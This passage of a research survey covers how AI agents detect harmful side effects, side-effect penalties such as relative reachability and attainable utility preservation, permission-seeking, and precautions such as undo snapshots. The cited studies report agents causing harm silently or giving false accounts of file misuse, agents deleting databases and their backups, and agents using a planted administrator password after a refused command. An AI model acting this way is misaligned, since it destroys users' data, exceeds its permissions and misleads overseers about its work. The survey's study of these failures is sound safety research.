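Training can improve the use of evidence. Singh and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, either on ordinary tasks alone or on a mixture of ordinary and changed tasks. The mixture raised the model's success rate on unseen changed tasks from 11 to 30 percent, and slightly improved its performance on the original tasks. Some failures are therefore due to how developers train the models, not to a lack of information.

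All these changes got in the agent's way. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested one that left the usual approach working. They added a complete solution to the task's environment and changed nothing else. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, three models came across the solution in 79 to 81 percent of runs but opened or used it in only 37 to 50 percent. In over 90 percent of runs in AppWorld's simulated apps, the models saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task", but they used the command in fewer than 7 percent.

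An agent may notice a planted solution and still ignore it, since using it could count as cheating. But when Engländer and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B more time to reason, the share of Terminal-Bench runs in which it used the solution rose from 11 to 37 percent. This suggests that in many of the shorter runs, the model had not considered what it had seen. In a separate test on software repairs, agents given a file-editing tool were less likely to use the solutions they found than agents without one.

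Both studies tested GPT-OSS-120B. It ran commands involving the changed component in 93 to 95 percent of AGNI's changed tasks, because AGNI alters things that the task requires. The tasks in the other study did not require the planted solution. A harmful change outside the task resembles the planted solution more closely, but it may be harder to see and offers the agent no benefit.

### Benchmarks that select disruptive changes

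AGNI would have rejected the limestone floor because the old cleaning routine still passes every cleanliness test. Several earlier benchmarks use a similar filter.

Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022), in *RAPid-Learn*, include disruption in their definition of novelty and assume that at least one planned action will fail. Their agent plans how to build a pogo stick in a grid world based on Minecraft. The researchers then change the rules, for example so that trees break only if the agent is holding an axe. The agent detects the failure when an action's known effects do not appear, and it learns a way past the obstacle by trial and error. For each of five changes, the best version of the agent then succeeded in 95 to 99 percent of attempts. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles only changes that make the plan fail.

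In one of these tests, the agent had to stand one block away from a tree. Its planning model had no predicate for this position, but the agent still learned the right movements. An agent can therefore adapt to a feature without representing it, as long as a failure prompts it to learn.

*NovelGym* distinguishes changes that hinder the task, changes that help with it, and "nuisance" changes that affect neither the task nor the agent's representation of the world. (Boult and colleagues use "nuisance" for changes on which two measures of regret disagree.) None of the five changes in the *NovelGym* experiments is a nuisance. Four hinder the task, and one, a chest containing everything the agent needs, helps. Agents that combined planning with learning never responded to the chest, because they adapt only after an action fails. *NovelGym* leaves their entries blank in the results instead of counting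 a missed detection, on the grounds that the chest is not a novelty for these agents.

Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) explain the problem most clearly in *NovPhy*, a set of tests based on Angry Birds. They design the changed tasks so that no solution avoids the effects of the change, and they pair each one with a normal task that needs a different solution. As a result, they write, "novelty detection becomes trivial", because the agent only has to notice that its usual solution has stopped working. They note that separate trials, in which the same solution works before and after the change, could test detection properly, but they leave these out because they are mainly interested in adaptation.

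Much of this research came out of SAIL-ON, a programme on novelty run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It classifies novelties into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. These levels describe what changed and allow for changes that don't affect the task, but they don't record whether a change leaves a trace or harms anything outside the task. The programme also uses ratings of easy, medium and hard, which Doctor and colleagues say refer to detecting a novelty and coping with it. A later version of their paper, *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), mentions only coping.

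The programme's scores have the same limitation. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes how evaluators scored a Monopoly-playing agent. One score was the share of trials in which the agent detected a change without an earlier false alarm. Another compared the agent's win rate after the change with a standard agent's win rate before it. Neither score could measure harm to anything outside the game.

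*NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to an exception. It recorded an agent building a pogo stick in a modified version of Minecraft, with 51 types of added object that neither help nor hinder the agent. But it filtered for visibility instead, dropping images in which the unusual object filled less than 1 percent of the picture. Even on the remaining images, detection was poor, and the best method scored 0.75, where guessing would score 0.5. With the threshold set so that 80 percent of alarms were correct, every method flagged less than 3 percent of the images that contained something new.

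In a second *NovelCraft* test, a program applied expectation-based detection to 26 variables from the game's written record of each moment. Feeney and colleagues hid the names of unfamiliar objects, which would have revealed the changes, so the program had to detect them through their effects on familiar variables. They tested only changes that affect play, such as fences around the trees or a thief. With the threshold set so that 95 percent of alarms were correct, the program caught 5 percent of the changed games. Adding the images raised this to 75 percent.

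The other 51 objects, with their names hidden, would have made a good test of changes that leave the task intact, but Feeney and colleagues excluded them as unsuitable for this experiment.

An invented example shows how much this selection could matter. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 changes, of which 200 stop its plan and 800 do not. It detects 80 percent of the disruptive changes and raises an alarm on 5 percent of the others, which is its false-alarm rate. A benchmark that keeps only disruptive changes would report a detection rate of 80 percent, but the rate over all the changes would be 20 percent.

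### An experiment that would measure the missing cases

Researchers could measure detection directly by injecting changes that cause harm but leave the task intact, and controlling how strong a trace each one leaves. AGNI could produce such changes if its main filter were reversed to keep only changes that damage something outside the task while the old solution still passes.

For the cleaning robot, the experiment could run in a simulator:

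1. One team writes a planning model for cleaning a building. Another team, which has not seen the model, lists the ways in which cleaning could cause harm. The experiment uses the harms that the model has no features for.
2. The simulator tracks each harm with a variable that the robot cannot observe. The researchers choose how strongly the damage affects a represented feature, such as travel time.
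3. They run the robot with and without the harmful change at each strength, including zero, and count the alarms.
4. They compare the robot's hit rate with the best that any detector could achieve.

The table gives that best rate for records of 35 runs, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. It assumes, as before, that travel time has a standard deviation of 20 seconds and is the only feature affected.

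| Increase in average travel time | Highest possible hit rate |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 5 percent |
| 2 seconds | 15 percent |
| 5 seconds | 43 percent |
| 10 seconds | 91 percent |
| 20 seconds | Over 99 percent |

If a change left no trace, a hit rate clearly above 5 percent would mean the simulator was revealing it in some unintended way. If the robot caught only 30 percent of the changes that add 10 seconds, it would be missing usable evidence, and a better detector would help. If it caught 14 percent of those that add 2 seconds, it would be close to the best rate the evidence allows, and only more runs, a new sensor or an outside observer could improve the result.

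A similar test would work for agents that use the command line. Suppose the task is to empty a temporary folder, and another program has started keeping its only copy of some records there. Deleting everything passes the task's tests but destroys the records. The researchers could give the records ordinary or unusual names, add a note to the folder, or have the delete command print a warning. They would count how often the agent raised the problem before deleting anything.

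These tests would show how well agents use traces of a given strength. Estimating how common each strength is requires a sample of real harms, chosen without regard to whether anyone had noticed them. Researchers could inspect buildings where robots have worked for a year, list all the damage they find, and check the robots' logs for traces of each kind. Incident reports would not be suitable, because people mostly report damage they have seen.

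The share of harms that leave usable evidence could greatly affect how many a detector can catch. If 60 percent of harms left no trace, 20 percent added 2 seconds and 20 percent added 10 seconds, the best possible detector would catch about 24 percent of them in 35 runs. If 10 percent left no trace, 20 percent added 2 seconds and 70 percent added 10 seconds, it would catch about 67 percent.

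## What the absence of an alarm says about side effects

The owner of a building usually knows only whether the cleaning robot has raised an alarm. A year without alarms is evidence that the floor was safe, but not proof, because some gaps in the robot's model lead to harms that leave no trace, and the robot can't report those gaps. The strength of the evidence depends mainly on how many harms do leave a trace.

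### How far silence lowers the chance of harm

Suppose a company runs the same robot in 1,000 buildings. In 100 of them, something has changed that makes the robot's work harmful, and in 60 of those the harm leaves a trace. The detector raises an alarm in 90 percent of the buildings where harm leaves a trace. It also raises one in 5 percent of the harmless buildings and 5 percent of those where harm leaves no trace. These numbers are illustrative.

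| Type of building | Number | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm with a trace | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Harm without a trace | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| No harm | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Total | 1,000 | 101 | 899 |

Of the 899 silent robots, 44 (4.9 percent) are doing harm. Silence therefore lowers the estimated chance of harm by about half, from 10 percent. An alarm is much stronger evidence, since 56 of the 101 buildings with an alarm have a harmful change.

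If a better detector caught every harm with a trace, the six missed cases would disappear but the other 38 would remain. The chance of harm after silence would fall only to 4.3 percent. In general, if p is the chance of harm beforehand and t is the share of harms that leave a trace, the lowest chance that silence can establish is

```
p × (1 − t) / (1 − p × t)
```

The false-alarm rate cancels out, because it removes the same fraction of harmless buildings and of buildings with untraceable harm.

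| Share of harms with a trace | Chance of harm after silence, if the detector catches 90 percent of them | If it catches all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 30 percent | 7.5 percent | 7.2 percent |
| 60 percent | 4.9 percent | 4.3 percent |
| 90 percent | 2.1 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 100 percent | 1.2 percent | 0 percent |

A longer period without an alarm has the same limit. More data helps the detector find faint traces, which lowers the figure from 4.9 percent towards 4.3 percent, but even ten years without an alarm cannot bring it below 4.3 percent.

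Nobody knows the values of p and t for real deployments, and collections of incidents do not supply p. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) reports actual harm in 24 percent of the 336 records in its main group, but warns that such shares depend on how people disclose incidents and do not estimate how often agents fail. If an owner assumes that 90 percent of harms leave a trace when only 30 percent do, the owner will estimate a 2.1 percent chance that a silent robot has caused harm, instead of 7.5 percent.

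### Agents that have the evidence and stay silent

The calculation assumes that the agent reports whatever it detects, but agents built on language models often do not. *SEAM* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer through its screen. They refused a harmful action when the request stated the harm, but often carried it out when the evidence was only on the screen. Depending on the configuration, the agent caused the harm without telling the user in 14.5 to 76.7 percent of runs, and caused it and reported it in at most 1.6 percent. When the decisive fact was in an email that the agent did not need to read for the task, the agent opened it in at most 6 percent of runs, although it then stopped in eight of the nine runs where it did so.

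User reports show the same pattern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the report described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing was wrong in 68 percent of cases and gave a false account in another 11 percent. These shares are probably too high, because people tend to report the worst cases. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) avoided that bias by running small open-weight models on database tasks in controlled trials. In at least 20 percent of the trials that caused damage, the agent left no usable account of it. Most of those agents had run out of turns before they could report.

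If the robots in the 1,000 buildings reported only half of the traceable harms they detected, there would be no alarm in 71 of the buildings where harm occurred, instead of 44. The chance of harm given no alarm would be 7.7 percent.

Users may also take a finished task as a sign that all is well. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests how reliable that sign is. Eleven models each attempted 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, and a program checked every change they made against a list of changes the user had authorised. On the 156 tasks with an unambiguous request, agents made an unauthorised change in 8.4 percent of all runs and in 4.1 percent of the runs that reached the goal. Knowing that a run succeeded therefore halves the estimated chance of a side effect, about the same reduction as the silent alarm gives in the example.

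*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 coding tasks that an agent can complete correctly while doing damage. In one, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and doesn't append the same text again if it runs twice. One agent prevented the repetition by emptying the source file. Four frontier agents completed 95 percent of the tasks on average, but only 37 percent without causing the specific harm that each task was designed to test. Chen and colleagues searched for tasks on which weaker agents did harm, so the result doesn't show how often harm occurs in ordinary work. It does show that, on some kinds of task, most runs can produce both correct output and serious damage.

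An agent that empties a file can name the file, so most of these harms do not come from a missing concept. They seem to involve features that the agent represents but does not monitor, and better checks could prevent many of them. That leaves open whether an agent that is careful about change in general can also avoid harms it has no feature for.

### Penalising the loss of reachable states

Side-effect penalties lower an agent's reward whenever its actions change the world in certain ways, even if no alarm has gone off. This means nobody has to list the harms in advance.

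Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise actions that leave the agent with fewer options. In the simplest version, the reachability R(x; y) is the highest probability with which the agent could ever get from state x to state y. The agent compares its current state with a *baseline*, the state it would be in if it had done nothing on its last step:

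```
penalty      = average over all states y of max(R(baseline; y) − R(current; y), 0)
total reward = task reward − β × penalty
```

In words, the penalty is the average loss of reachability, and β sets its weight.

Relative reachability averages over all states, so its penalty grows with the damage. A simpler rule, which penalizes the agent only if it can't return to the baseline, gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In a test where the shortest route pushed a box irretrievably into a corner, agents with the simpler rule took that route, while agents with relative reachability took a slightly longer one. The choice of baseline also matters. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, an agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.

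"All states" means all the states in the agent's model. Suppose the cleaning robot can scrub a dirty square with detergent, for a task reward of 10, or with plain water, for a reward of 7. It cannot make a clean square dirty again. With β = 16, its choice depends on whether the model has a variable for floor damage:

| Action | Penalty without the variable | Total reward | Penalty with the variable | Total reward |
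|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub with detergent | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Scrub with water | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the variable, a square has only two states, clean and dirty. Either kind of scrubbing makes the dirty state unreachable, so the penalty is one half either way and the robot prefers detergent. That whole penalty is for removing dirt, which is the robot's job. With the variable, a square has four states. Detergent makes both intact states unreachable, a loss of two in four, while water makes only "dirty and intact" unreachable, a loss of one in four, so the robot prefers water.

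Relative reachability can accidentally protect a feature the agent doesn't represent if the harmful action also makes represented states unreachable and the agent's model predicts this. A robot with no concept of a vase might have learned that pushing into a certain square leaves the square blocked. It avoids the push to keep the square reachable, and the vase survives. Etching the stone floor doesn't block any squares, so the floor isn't protected in this way.

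The exact measure is also impractical outside small grid worlds, because the agent must work out the reachability of every state from every other. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative set of states instead, but someone would have to decide what the set should represent.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change over goals instead of states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it does not pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The rule is

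```
penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|
total reward  = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, nothing)
```

The penalty is the total change in the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. Suppose that by doing nothing the agent could collect 10 for one auxiliary goal and 20 for another, and that pushing a crate would change these to 4 and 23. The penalty is 6 + 3 = 9, which is then divided by 30, the total for doing nothing. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the push reduces the agent's reward by 0.67 × 9/30, or about 0.2.

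The penalty counts gains in the agent's ability to achieve goals as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from doing this.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds with side effects such as wedging a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. Each auxiliary goal assigned a random value between 0 and 1 to every state. A version that planned with an accurate model of the world got the best result in all five worlds. In a simpler version, as few as five random goals prevented side effects. The designers' true goal was not in the set. But actions that ruin one goal tend to affect many others, so protecting random goals often protected the true one too.

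The agent can avoid a harm that nobody described to it, even if no auxiliary goal concerns that harm, but only if its model includes a feature that the harm changes. In the grid worlds, "crate in the corner" and "crate against the wall" are different states, so random goals nearly always assign them different values. The cleaning robot represents intact and etched limestone as the same state, so every auxiliary goal assigns them the same value. If the etching changes nothing else that the robot represents, using a thousand random goals instead of thirty would not help the robot detect it.

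A trace can again give accidental protection. If etching made the wheels slip and added 10 seconds to a 16-minute run, an auxiliary goal of crossing the corridor quickly would become about 1 percent harder to achieve. Once the robot had learned this, the penalty for using detergent would be slightly above zero. But the penalty would depend only on the delay, so the robot would be penalized very little for ruining the floor.

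Saisubramanian and colleagues draw the same conclusion about both methods, which assume a state representation good enough to calculate the deviations. A more recent extension, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), uses scores from separate evaluators and adjusts the weight of the penalty to observed losses, so it still depends on someone observing the harm.

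### Planning around side effects, and learned models

Planners of the STRIPS kind can count side effects directly. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, describe three quantities that a planner can minimise, which they had introduced with a colleague in 2022:

- the number of represented features that the plan changes
- the number of possible goals that the plan puts out of reach for other agents, given a list of agents and their goals
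- the number of possible goals that other agents can no longer achieve by following their usual policies

The last two counts separate harmful changes from harmless ones by their effect on other agents. In one example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil into every cell it crosses, and a beaver and a raccoon cannot enter the oily cells. If the truck aims only to reach the factory, its oil blocks the animals from their goals. If it also minimises how many of their goals it makes unreachable, it cleans up a few cells on the way.

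In this example, the designers wrote variables for the oil by hand. Without them, none of the three counts would include the contamination. An agent may still avoid unrepresented side effects by accident, because a plan that changes few represented features may also change few unrepresented ones. A robot that moves two crates instead of five is less likely to crush something that nobody listed. But when the harm comes from the one change that the task requires, as in scrubbing a floor, the agent has no less disruptive plan to choose.

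Klassen and colleagues expect the problem to grow as planners learn their models from data. When one person writes both the model and the goal, the two usually fit together, and writing the model makes them think about what could go wrong. Someone who sets a goal for a learned model may not know which features it contains or how its terms match the world, such as what size of object counts as "small". An untrained user may also expect the planner to fill in common sense. The model may also lack the vocabulary to describe a harm, and then the user cannot directly tell the planner to avoid it, even after thinking of it.

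A learned model may also wrongly predict that a harm cannot happen. *False Prophets* (2026) describes an agent whose world model included a setting that pointed to the agent's workspace. The setting did not exist on the agent's machine, so its command deleted system programs instead.

Learned models may also have much larger vocabularies than any a person would write, so a planner could notice a broken vase that the user never mentioned. Klassen and colleagues therefore ask researchers to build models that learn more of an action's effects than the goal requires. Such models would make penalties more useful, but the planner would still not know which of thousands of changes matter.

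Even a detailed physical model can leave out a whole category of harm. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) studies changes to what people believe. In one simulation, a robot has a complete description of a wet kitchen floor and its warning sign. It takes the shortest route and knocks over the sign, and a person who cannot see that the floor is wet slips. A robot that takes account of the person's losses, but assumes that the person can see everything, also knocks over the sign. The robot walks around the sign only when its model includes the limits of the person's view.

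### Asking which features may change

An agent can ask permission for the changes it needs instead of penalising every change. Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed a method for this in 2018. As Saisubramanian and colleagues describe it, the agent first marks every feature it is unsure about as locked and looks for a plan that changes none of them. If it finds such a plan, the agent carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person which features it may change and plans again.

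People have limited patience, so the agent must choose its questions well. It uses *minimax regret*, a rule that minimizes the largest possible difference between the reward it gets and the reward it could have got if it had known all the answers. In an invented example, a robot can deliver a box by crossing a rug, moving a vase or moving a chair, for rewards of 10, 7 and 4. It does not know which of these changes are acceptable, and it can ask about only one.

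| Question | Worst case | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| May I cross the rug? | The answer is no, but moving the vase was acceptable | 7 |
| May I move the vase? | The answer is no, but crossing the rug was acceptable | 10 |
| May I move the chair? | The answer is no, but crossing the rug was acceptable | 10 |

The robot therefore asks about the rug. If it could ask two questions, it would also ask about the vase, which would lower the worst regret to 4.

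Unlike the penalties, the method leaves a locked feature unchanged until a person agrees to change it. But the agent can lock or ask about only the features on its list. The cleaning robot might ask whether it may change how clean the floor is, and the manager would agree. That answer would authorise the scrubbing that etches the stone, unless the question happened to remind the manager of the detergent.

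### Caution that needs no alarm

Some precautions work whether or not the agent has a feature for the harm. An owner can limit how much the robot does and how fast, and can restrict it to actions that someone can undo.

Suppose the robot uses detergent on only four of the forty squares for the first 40 nights and scrubs the rest with plain water. If the detergent etches the stone, the cleaner will notice the dull patches after about 40 nights, as before, but the robot will have damaged four squares instead of forty. The patches may also be easier to see beside intact stone. The trial limits the damage even if the robot has no concept of etching, but someone has to inspect the floor before night 41, when the robot would otherwise start using detergent on the other 36 squares.

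Working more slowly helps only in some cases. If an expert inspects the floor every 30 days, scrubbing every third night instead of every night means 10 damaging scrubs before the inspection rather than 30. But if the damage becomes visible only after 40 scrubs, working more slowly delays the damage without reducing it.

Undoing an action, when possible, is the strongest of these precautions. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. It also takes snapshots, so the agent can inspect what each command did and reverse it. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents found and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them.

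Those three cases show how undoing differs from a penalty. A penalty covers only the features in the agent's model, whereas a snapshot copies the files whole, including properties that neither the agent nor its designers considered.

Kaya and colleagues found that the ability to undo mistakes also mattered a great deal in databases. Cassandra, which by default takes a snapshot before it deletes a table, permanently lost protected data in none of 432 trials. MySQL and SQLite lost some in 15 percent of trials. The gap is partly due to the experiment, which cleared the MySQL log that might have restored the data. In more than half of all the trials with losses, only a backup copy was lost. In a separate test with scripted mistakes and no AI model, the vendors' minimum backup procedures restored all the protected data on four databases.

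The backup has to be out of the agent's reach. Kaya and colleagues describe an incident in February 2026 in which a coding agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, an online course provider, together with its automatic snapshots. The data was recovered because Amazon's support staff had another snapshot. In April, an agent at the company PocketOS deleted a storage volume that held both the database and its backups. The hosting provider recovered the data from its own copies, then changed its system to delay deletions.

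Owners can also withhold dangerous tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) argues that whether a model's bad tendencies turn into harm depends on the tools it has. Tool makers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the standard for these labels treats them only as hints. A label also reflects what the tool's maker thought of, so the maker of a floor scrubber would probably not have labelled it destructive.

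Restoring files cannot repair etched stone or take back a leaked password. In 40 percent of the file incidents that Zhong and colleagues could classify, the user could not fully recover what was lost. Recovery also depends on someone finding the damage in time. If the owner keeps snapshots for 30 days and discovers a corrupted file 40 days after the damage, the good copy is gone. These precautions do not require the agent to detect the harm, but most only give people more time to detect it.

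The owner can keep money in reserve to pay for harm that nobody can undo, though this doesn't prevent the harm. In 100 buildings with the rates used above, about 90 robots raise no alarm, and four or five of those are doing harm. At $5,000 a floor, the expected repair bill for those four or five is about $22,000.

### What caution costs

Caution reduces cleaning value in every building, including those where detergent is harmless. In the trial with four squares, each of the other 36 loses 3 units of cleaning value a night, or 120 over 40 nights. If p is the chance that detergent harms the floor and D is the loss from a ruined square in the same units, water is worth using when p × D is greater than 120.

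| What the owner knows | Chance of harm, p | Damage per square that justifies the caution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 percent | More than 1,200 |
| The robot has raised no alarm | 4.9 percent | More than 2,450 |
| A perfect detector of traces has raised no alarm | 4.3 percent | More than 2,820 |

The absence of an alarm therefore justifies somewhat less caution. It is a good reason to stop protecting things that are cheap to replace, but not a floor worth ten times these amounts.

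In a test on 115 of the office tasks, *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports that telling language-model agents to confirm before acting cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 percent in three models, but goal completion fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Goal completion fell less when agents previewed their changes, but previewing clearly reduced unauthorised changes in only one model. Zhong and colleagues note that many users who are frequently asked for approval end up approving everything blindly. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as without it and interrupted users less, probably because it postpones the review instead of blocking the work.

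Restrictions can also lead agents to look for a way around them. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a database and gave agents limited permissions. In 24 of 4,032 trials, an agent used the password, mostly after the database had refused a command.

A large side-effect penalty can keep an agent from finishing its task. In the grid worlds of Turner and colleagues, finishing the task ended the episode and with it the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal. When the penalty weight λ was above 1, the penalty for finishing exceeded the reward, so the agent never finished. A designer who keeps raising the penalty to protect features that the model lacks will eventually stop the agent from finishing, and the limestone will still be unprotected.
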